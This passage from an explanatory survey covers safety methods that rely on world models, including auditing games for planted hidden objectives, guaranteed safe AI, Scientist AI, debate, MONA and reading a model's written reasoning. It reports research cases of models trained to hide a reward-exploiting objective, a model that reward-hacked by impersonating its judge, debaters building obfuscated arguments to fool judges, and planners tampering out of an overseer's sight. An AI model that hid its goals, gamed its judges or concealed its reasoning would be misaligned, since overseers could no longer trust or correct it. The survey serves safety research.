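About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, that roughly correspond to the layout of the maze. The researchers picked out by eye 11 channels that tracked the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze, and recorded whether the network's preferred move changed at the point where the routes diverge. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

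They could also often send the network to a chosen part of the maze by raising just one of the 32,768 activations, though this didn't work everywhere. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

All this required only a detectable feature that the network used. The channels are a small map of where the cheese is, and they don't have to predict anything. The edits changed where the network registered the cheese without giving it a new goal, and it responded as it would have to cheese in that place. Retargeting in Wentworth's sense would mean making it look for something other than cheese.

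### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban well even though its designers gave it no explicit world model.

Researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Probes on the agent's activations did far better than probes on the board, which suggests that the agent had already worked out these moves. The decoded moves usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The plans improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving. In some levels, the agent seemed to plan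 an obvious route first, find that it was blocked and switch to a longer one.

To test whether the agent used these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They then tried to steer the agent onto the long route by adding the probes' directions to its activations. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, with the range across its three layers.

| Intervention | Directions from trained probes | Random directions |
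|---|---|---|
| Send the agent the long way | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Push a box the long way | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The interventions needed only the plan features, but those features are predictions about where the agent and the boxes will go. So the agent has at least a partial world model, which predicts the consequences of the plan it is considering. The probes don't show that it could predict the result of every possible move.

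Bush and colleagues already knew the agent's goal, which was to solve Sokoban levels. Their interventions didn't change that goal, since a successful one still ended with every box on a target. For safety, the most useful part of their work may be the ability to read a plan before the agent carries it out. This was unusually easy here because the researchers could guess which concepts a plan would contain.

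### Audits for a planted objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a language model's hidden objective without knowing it in advance. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test and a repeat of the training on another model.

The training began with documents about 52 made-up biases of reward models, the systems that score an AI's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate is unsuitable. Further training taught the model to exploit such biases and to hide this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the original model found its objective. One of the techniques was a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations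 down into features, which people can label by looking at the text that activates them.

In the replication, the final stage of training made the model so hard to question that it almost never confessed, even when the interrogator already knew the secret. But one feature was active when the model added a needless decimal point, recommended a film or told the user to vote, all of which exploit the supposed biases. It was also active on the documents that had described those biases. However, the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text, and nobody tested whether it would have led an auditor to the objective.

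The planted objective may have relied on a simple world model. The researchers left five biases out of the reward training, so the model had encountered them only in text, but it learned to exploit those too. This suggests that it was using stored information about what reward models score highly, and not just repeating behavior that had been rewarded. But an auditor could detect the objective by finding a feature that accompanied it, without finding that stored information.

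*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores a model gives to possible next words before and after fine-tuning, so it doesn't need to read activations. On the original audit model, the words that stood out included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that figures in one of the biases. "AI" also stood out, which pointed to what the biases had in common.

*AuditBench* extended the test to 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses. It found the behaviour 35.5% of the time by chatting alone, and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, which used another AI to write varied openings for the model to continue. On average, tools that used activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training,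 these tools made the investigator slightly less successful.

Finding a relevant feature also wasn't always enough. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of such problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that different versions of a quirk showed up about equally often in behaviour. Some versions were still much easier than others for tools to detect from the models' activations. Detection was often harder when the researchers had mixed the quirk into the model's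 ordinary training, which is closer to how an unintended goal would arise. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) found that methods that rely on outputs worked best on models that mentioned their planted bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). The strongest reason to look inside a model is that it might act on a goal without ever writing it down. But in *AuditBench*, the tools that look inside were least useful on the models most strongly trained not to confess.

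## Safety plans that start from an explicit world model

Retargeting a search and auditing a model for hidden objectives both depend on what training happened to produce inside a network. Some researchers would rather start with a world model that people write or specify, and keep it as a separate component. Such a world model is designed, whereas an emergent one forms inside a network as a by-product of training on some other task.

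Engineers who build a world model into a system know where it is and that the system uses it, so the main doubt is whether it is accurate. With an emergent world model, people also have to find it in the network's activations and work out whether the system uses it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model predicts how the AI system's actions would affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines, in the world model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

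A verifier needs a world model to check whether a command would lead to the loss of the diamond. Without one, it can only check rules about outputs, such as "never send the command that opens the vault".

The AI system that proposes the actions can be an opaque network trained by any method. The approach therefore depends on a world model, but the AI system itself need not contain one.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

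| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | Causal models that a machine-learning system generates, and that people test against models of their own |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
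| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world |

The simulator at level 1 is as hard to inspect as the SmartVault's predictor. A single system can mix levels, for instance by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser model of the people around it.

### Checking a plan for the vault

Suppose the specification allows at most a 1% chance that the diamond leaves the vault in the next hour. According to the world model, the chance of a theft in any minute is at most 0.01% when the east door is locked and 0.1% when it is unlocked.

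The AI system proposes to unlock the door for five minutes to let a cleaner in. The verifier adds up the worst cases:

55 × 0.01% + 5 × 0.1% = 1.05%

This is over the limit, so the verifier rejects the plan. The system then proposes four minutes, which lowers the total to 0.96%, and the verifier approves.

The proof is only about the world model, however. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for carrying it over to the real world. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification for *n* steps will meet it in reality with probability at least

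(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.1%, the chance that the model is right for all 60 minutes is at least 0.999⁶⁰, or about 94%. That leaves up to a 6% chance that the model fails and the proof no longer applies. The owners asked for a risk of theft below 1%, but they can only guarantee that it is below about 7%. Over a full day, the chance that the model is right throughout could be as low as 24%.

Even this assumes that ε holds for the plans the AI system proposes. A system that searches for plans the verifier will approve may find the world model's mistakes. For example, if the model leaves out a skylight, it will show no added risk from moving the guard who watches that skylight. The model could then be wrong about many of the plans that reach the verifier, even if it is right about nearly all ordinary plans.

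Dalrymple and colleagues suggest watching for signs that the world model is inaccurate and switching to a backup controller if they appear. Approving plans for shorter periods also gives errors less time to accumulate. But the monitoring relies on sensors, which a thief could fool.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose to learn the world model from data but to keep it separate from any goal. Their Scientist AI has a world model that generates theories to explain its observations, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. For a question *X* and a possible answer *Y*, the ideal output is

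P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *T*) · P(*T* | *D*)

where *D* is the data and the sum runs over all theories *T*. Each theory contributes in proportion to how probable the data make it.

One use is as a guardrail, which estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Suppose an AI agent wants to hire a new alarm company for the vault. There is a 95% chance that the company is honest, in which case the risk of theft is 0.1%, and a 5% chance that thieves run it, in which case the risk is 60%. The overall risk is about 3.1%. A system that considered only the more likely possibility would estimate the risk at 0.1%.

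Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI can be a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world. They want to keep the intelligence, leave out the goals and limit the system's influence to the probabilities it reports. Each question has one correct probability according to the world model, so a perfectly trained system couldn't pick a different answer to influence people. People could prevent self-fulfilling predictions by asking about a hypothetical world in which the system doesn't exist. But someone could still turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and telling it what happened.

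The system is also meant to separate what is true from what people say. If its data include the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", it should treat this as evidence that somebody wrote the sentence, and the truth of the claim as a hidden variable. This faces the same difficulty as training an honest reporter in ELK.

Scientist AI's world model is only partly designed. People choose its structure and require its theories to be causal explanations made of logical statements, in ordinary or formal language, but the system learns the theories. Bengio and colleagues expect its answers to approach the correct probabilities as computing power increases, but with any finite amount the answers are approximations and are not guaranteed to be correct.

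They also plan, in the short term, to fine-tune an existing frontier model into a guardrail. That would be quicker, but the guardrail would inherit the original model's emergent picture of the world, and possibly its tendency to imitate people. The long-term plan avoids this by training a new system from scratch.

### How much of the world to include

Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that a guardrail needs to model people and society as well as physics, because AI can do harm through them too. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that an accurate model of human behaviour would amount to a human-level AI, and that people might not be able to interpret it. They propose instead to list the things a person might do and require the plan to be safe in every case. For example, a cleaner might leave on time, prop the door open or lend someone the key. People can still read such a model,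 but as the list grows, the verifier will reject a larger number of useful plans.

They also reply that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is true, but some methods assume much less. For example, a switch that cuts the AI system's power doesn't depend on a forecast of what the cleaner will do.

They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible to build. It doesn't follow that people could build one good enough for a verifier. The AI only has to be right about one plan that works, while the verifier's model has to be right about every plan the verifier approves. The AI's model may also be one that nobody can audit.

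Worden thinks the world model must consist of symbolic AI or conventional software, because nobody can form a workable theory of how a large neural network behaves. Worden compares such a network to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Passing 120 tests would show only that those 120 answers are right. Worden's requirement would rule out Scientist AI's inference machine, which is a neural network. The claim that nobody can form a workable theory is too strong, since simple probes could predict many of the Sokoban agent's moves, and that is a partial theory of a network. But a partial theory may not be enough to prove a bound on the risk.

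### Harm in the model's own variables

A specification, like a planner's goal, can only refer to what the world model represents. A model of atoms might predict very well but have no variable for whether someone has been harmed. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even with a perfect model of physics, you couldn't tell whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. A more abstract model can make harm easier to define, but its predictions may be less accurate.

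Engineers could train a neural network to connect human concepts such as harm to physical states, but they would need to know whether the network's concepts match ours. They could instead require a chatbot never to give advice that it "believes" is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs to verify this.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting with tasks for which safety is easy to define, such as building a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens or a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. For harder tasks, engineers can use a rule that is stricter than necessary, such as requiring that the AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. This approach is convincing for the synthesiser, but less so for a general-purpose assistant, which would be of little use if it couldn't influence anything.

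### ARIA and LawZero in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple launched. The programme's original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

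In November 2025 the agency cancelled plans to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving so fast that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without the agency's help.

The programme published a new thesis in May 2026 under a new director. Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for formal modelling and verification, which it will apply first to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding. ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for applications that control physical systems. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

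World models remain central to the tools, but they are much easier to use in cybersecurity. Software follows exact rules, so the world model may need little more than the permitted inputs and some assumptions about what an attacker can do. A good precedent is seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Ammann notes that as AI takes over more of the proving, people will need to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions.

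Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is developing Scientist AI. LawZero launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September it announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reports that LawZero also has a formal safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for a non-agentic AI that would monitor and block models already in use.

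### Using a language model as a predictor

People and society are hard to model by hand, but language models have already learned a great deal about both from text. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) ask how people could use a language model safely without solving ELK. Their approach relies on a world model that emerges during training, not one that people design.

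They compare a language model's training data to the output of a camera. The SmartVault's camera turns the state of the vault into footage, and the internet, along with the software that collects and filters its pages, turns the state of the world into text. To predict this text well, a model needs to represent the parts of the world that influence the text and how those parts come to be recorded in it.

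A prompt then works like an observation. The model infers what kind of world would produce that text and predicts what the "camera" would show next. For example, people might give it a page announcing a researcher's project and ask what the results were one year after the announcement. To answer well, the model would have to predict what the researcher did during that year.

People can only tell the model what the camera shows, not what is true, so it may infer something they didn't intend. If they tell it that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, it might infer that he has gone home to family. If the model also had information that Hubinger grew up in the Bay Area, it might instead infer that there had been an earthquake.

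A more serious danger is that the model will predict the output of another AI. Suppose people ask for an outstanding research paper from some future year. The model expects AI systems to write 5% of papers that year, but also expects an AI's paper to be 50 times as likely as a person's to be that good. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an AI wrote the paper is

(0.05 × 50) / (0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 72%

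The model will therefore usually output its prediction of what an AI would write. If the predicted author is a malicious AI that would hide something harmful in the paper, an accurate prediction will include the harmful part. Asking for even better work could further raise the probability the model assigns to an AI author.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest choosing prompts that make the model predict people instead. Including a human author's name might help, but the name is only one more observation for the model to condition on, and the model may treat it as possibly fake.

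This strategy's safety guarantee depends on an emergent world model, because the argument for it assumes that the language model is predicting the world. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model could instead be a loose collection of rules of thumb, or a deceptive agent seeking power. They argue that a capable model must represent more than individual authors, because what people write depends on their surroundings. This is a good reason to expect some kind of world model, but it doesn't rule out a deceptive agent, which would also have one.

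They also assume that the predictor is myopic, meaning it makes each prediction as accurate as possible and doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. They think training is more likely to produce this goal than most others because the goal is so simple. But they aren't sure that a model still works as a predictor after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard part of chatbot training. They note that a model trained only on text from the past may not be able to predict text from the future, which some of the most useful prompts would ask for.

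## Debate and other methods that judge only what the model outputs

Eliciting latent knowledge, retargeting a search and conditioning a predictor rely on a world model inside a network, and guaranteed safe AI relies on a separate one outside it. Behaviour-only strategies seem to need neither, because they use only a model's outputs and rewards. The most developed of them is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

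In debate, two copies of a model answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which copy gave the most true, useful information. The reward is zero-sum, so neither copy can gain by helping the other fool the judge. After training, people can use the model's first answer without holding a debate.

In the vault example, one copy's argument might be that a plan keeps the diamond safe, and the other's reply might be that step 14 lets someone replace the camera feed. The owners then only have to decide whether that is true of step 14, which is much easier than understanding the whole plan.

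Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are actually six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and Bob, the other debater, picks a half where the count is wrong. They repeat this on the half he picks until one number is left.

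| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's counts add up at each stage and that 15 is not prime, so Alice loses. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no winning reply. Doubling the range adds only one round, so 20 rounds are enough for about a million numbers.

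In the general version, the judge is an algorithm *H* that reads the question *q* and the debaters' statements, and outputs 1 if Alice wins. Alice can force a win if

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

This means that Alice can open with a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge sides with her. Irving and colleagues use a standard result from complexity theory to show that such debates can settle any question in PSPACE. These are the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer, given unlimited time, using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question (like *n*², not 2ⁿ). A judge who only checks one agent's answer can settle the questions in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

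The theorem assumes that the judge runs in polynomial time and applies the chosen test without error. It also assumes that the number of statements grows at most polynomially and that both debaters play optimally, however much computation that takes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to settle everything in PSPACE.

The theorem does not refer to what the debaters believe. "Optimal play" only describes which statements a debater makes in reply to which others, so two enormous tables of memorised replies would satisfy the theorem as well as two systems that understood arithmetic. In the theorem, a lie is just a false statement, although the word, as used in the informal claim, suggests a belief. Irving and colleagues also stress that debate places no restriction on the structure of the agents.

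### What the honest side has to be able to do

Bob could win only if he knew which half of the range had the wrong count. That is easy to work out for 16 numbers, but for 2²⁰⁰⁰ numbers it would take more computation than anyone will ever have. The theorem leaves out this difficulty because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computation. A real debater must be able to produce the winning reply, so it needs the relevant knowledge in a form it can turn into statements the judge will accept.

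In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano distinguish broadly between knowledge a system works out step by step and knowledge it learns by generalising from data. Debate is designed for step-by-step reasoning. An expert may be right to be 90% confident in an answer but unable to write an argument that a layperson could check, because the confidence comes from experience with concepts the layperson doesn't have.

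Suppose a debater detects tampering because the diamond's shadow jumps between two frames. It can win by showing the judge those frames, so training rewards it for using this knowledge in its argument. But if the debater detects tampering through a faint statistical pattern learned from millions of hours of footage, saying "this looks wrong" won't help it win, because a dishonest debater can say the same thing. Training then gives it no reason to report what it has detected, so the knowledge stays latent.

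Even step-by-step knowledge can have this problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation short for an AI may be too long to write out in steps a person can judge.

Debate's guarantee therefore depends on something less than a full world model. The debater has to use its knowledge in its arguments, but that knowledge doesn't have to be decodable by a probe. It can even be stored in concepts unfamiliar to humans, as long as the debater can produce an argument in human ones.

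### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They fixed several problems with the rules, such as evasive answers, but found one they couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. The honest debater says that it has prime factors, because a reliable test shows that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater says that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there is no factor below some number *X* and that there is none above it. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without information about the factors that nobody can compute. The dishonest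 debater can keep splitting each claim in the same way, and almost any piece the judge checks will be true.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. The physics arguments were harder to recognise. To build one, a debater picks a relevant subclaim that is true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues for the subclaim, then repeats the process. Eventually it either reaches a true claim or has accumulated enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

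An honest argument can look much the same, because it may also be long and depend on every step. The honest debater says an error is unlikely, its opponent says there is probably one somewhere, and the judge can't tell which is right. Checking whether the argument matches how the debater reached its answer doesn't help, because even an honest debater may have used a shortcut that it must replace with a longer argument for the judge.

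Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find an error, or robust enough to survive a few errors. They think many important decisions have no such argument.

### Making the opponent bet

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what the second debater has to do. Alice, the prover, still breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Human judgement settles the last bet.

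Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and bets that 90% is too low, Alice gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Betting that Bob's estimate is too high also earns Alice nothing on average, so she can't gain from an error that neither of them can locate. Most of her remaining reward depends on whether Bob's estimate agrees with her original answer, and Bob can give a false answer a low probability. In each round, the rules also compare Bob's estimates for the subclaims with his earlier estimate for the claim they support, so he loses reward if he rejects a sound argument.

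This protection comes at a price, because Bob can also reject a correct argument by casting a little doubt on each of its steps. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only with a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion satisfies

P(conclusion wrong) ≤ ρε

ρ is high for a chain of ten steps that all have to be right. If each step has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors never coincide, the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 10. ρ is lower for the claim that most of twelve drug trials were positive, when eight were. Two of the eight would have to be wrong to remove the majority. In the worst case, exactly two always are, and if each of the eight is equally likely to be one of them, each has a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4.

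Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. If Alice has a stable argument and can answer all of its subquestions, Alice can earn an expected reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on nearly every question, where *d* is the depth of the argument. And for any strategy that Alice might use, Bob has a reply that limits Alice's average reward to

(share of questions Alice answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a small error term that Bob can reduce by using more computation. A prover that is right 60% of the time can therefore earn at most about 60% of what an honest one is guaranteed. Stability also makes training cheaper. With ten subclaims per round and five rounds, picking subclaims at random would catch a single error about once in 100,000 debates. With ρ at 4, a useful signal takes on the order of 1,000. These results come from a corrected version of July 2026, because an earlier preprint defined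 stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong.

The limit on dishonest provers doesn't require stability, so a lack of stable arguments makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. Likewise, Alice may fail to win with a true claim if unable to answer the subquestions, but Bob can still limit the reward for false claims. However, the proof shows only that a good enough Bob exists. Developers can't run the procedure that constructs Bob's strategy because it needs the true answers, so ordinary training would have to find a similar strategy without those answers.

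The requirement that Alice can answer every subquestion makes debate's hidden assumption explicit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an AI that meets this requirement "in some sense 'knows' the correct answer". They define this knowledge by what the AI outputs when asked, without referring to its activations. The SmartVault's predictor might fail the requirement even if it represented the tampering.

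### Experiments with weaker judges

The first experiment, by Irving and colleagues, used images of handwritten digits and a judge network that could see only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

By 2024, results with language models were mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate had helped judges when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see, but had helped much less when the judge could see everything. So some of the benefit probably came from the debaters finding evidence rather than exposing bad reasoning.

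Elasky and colleagues tested debate with judges that could see everything. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher than when the solver argued alone, on a measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the hidden assumption that a critic must know more than the judge to contribute anything.

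Rebuttals added nothing measurable, and nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. This fits poorly with the theory, in which most of the benefit comes from the successive rounds. A later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, reports gains in mathematics too, if the judge is above a certain level of ability.

Debate is meant for training models as well as checking their answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge. Sixty percent of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and its accuracy had fallen from its peak.

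Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, and with the critic it did not fall much after the peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The critic needed a word limit because without one it won almost every debate by writing at length. When the judge was even weaker, the critic invented quotations.

In one of their side experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic failed to get some of what it could work out across to the judge, even though it was rewarded for doing so. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy.

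Judges also differ in how they respond to debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people and AI models choose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies before and after reading a debate.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
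| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

People improved, but only to slightly better than a coin toss. They didn't improve when a single AI argued for one side and answered their questions.

Debaters can also sway people without better evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, fallacies or a misleading first impression. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the right suspect. The study kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so an average attempt might have less effect, but training would also select for manipulations that work.

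There is some evidence that debaters argue better for what they believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four language models moral and other subjective questions, and counted an answer as a belief if the model kept giving it when the question was repeated and reworded. The models won more often when they argued for these answers. But when they could choose a side, they tended to choose the one that the judge seemed to favour. An honest debater could also cause harm that the judge isn't looking for. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that true statements within the rules can still disclose information that they shouldn't.

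### Feedback on results

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs without a second model arguing against them, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This works even if the model has no world model, because training needs only the outputs and the ratings.

But the ratings depend on what the evaluator thinks happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rated how well it grasped a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be holding it, and people rated it highly. The system controlling the hand could learn to do this without predicting what people would think, because it only had to reach such a position by chance and be rewarded for it.

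So high ratings guarantee good behaviour only if the evaluator has an accurate picture of the world, whatever is inside the model. The impossibility theorem for behaviour-only training shows that if the evaluator can be wrong outside training, even a perfect record in training doesn't guarantee honesty. Replacing people with an AI judge makes feedback cheaper, but the impersonated judge in the mathematics experiment shows that it doesn't remove the problem.

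Lang and Forré propose to apply each rating to what the evaluator believed had happened. If people thought the hand had grasped the ball, training would reward grasping, not hovering. This requires a model of the evaluator's beliefs. They suggest building it from the internal features of a large AI model, assuming that a linear map can translate those features into human concepts. A method that judges only behaviour would then depend on representations that can be decoded and expressed in human concepts.

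### Feedback on steps

Process supervision rewards each step of a model's work instead of the final result. The vault's owners would rate "lock the east door" and "restart the camera" as separate actions, before seeing any footage. Good footage at the end would then add nothing to the reward for a strange sequence of actions.

The planner still doesn't need a world model, but the owners need a predictive one because they have to judge where each step will lead. The hope is that a model can't reach a result by a route nobody approved. This holds for actions that people can see and understand, but not for a written solution if the model found the answer another way and then wrote steps that would please the reader.

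When Kenton and colleagues asked their model to set out its solutions in numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. But the judge still based its verdict on the final answer, so the experiment tested the effect of the numbered format, not the effect of rewarding the steps.

A related method deals with plans that unfold over time. Suppose the planner loosens the camera's mount on Monday and slides a photograph in front of the lens on Tuesday, which earns a high reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the model to maximise the sum of present and future rewards,

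*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. Tuesday's reward therefore strengthens Monday's action. In *MONA* (2025), which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", Farquhar and colleagues train each action only on

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Loosening the mount now earns a reward only if the overseer approves of it when it happens.

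This removes the incentive to learn schemes in which an early step looks pointless to the overseer. The model can still cheat within a single step, for instance by covering the lens and collecting the reward at once, but Farquhar and colleagues think this is easier to address.

The agent needs no predictive world model for this, and the proof that capable agents must contain one doesn't cover agents that optimise only the immediate result of their next action. The foresight comes from the overseer, so if the overseer can't predict where an action will lead, the method loses useful plans that the overseer doesn't understand and may reward harmful ones that look helpful. It also gives no guarantee about plans the model could already make before this training, because removing the reward for a plan doesn't necessarily erase it.

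### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other AI systems can read it for signs of a problem. This is a behaviour-only method, because the reasoning is text that the model outputs. It can work on a model with no coherent world model, as long as the text reveals the problem. When Kenton and colleagues told their model to give wrong answers, it sometimes wrote that it was supposed to be wrong, which a reader could notice without knowing anything about the model's activations.

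It is much harder to show that a model is safe because its written reasoning looks harmless, since the text would have to contain whatever information drives the action. If the model can't do a task without writing things down, some of that information has to be in the text, though a reader may not recognise it. If it can, the text may be only a justification. In the obfuscated-argument experiments, even honest people sometimes had to give an argument that differed from how they had reached their conclusion.

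Training on the written reasoning could make this worse. If an evaluator penalises every mention of tampering, the planner can avoid the penalty either by not tampering or by tampering without mentioning it. The evaluator can't tell which from the text alone.

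## Corrigibility: keeping a system open to correction and shutdown

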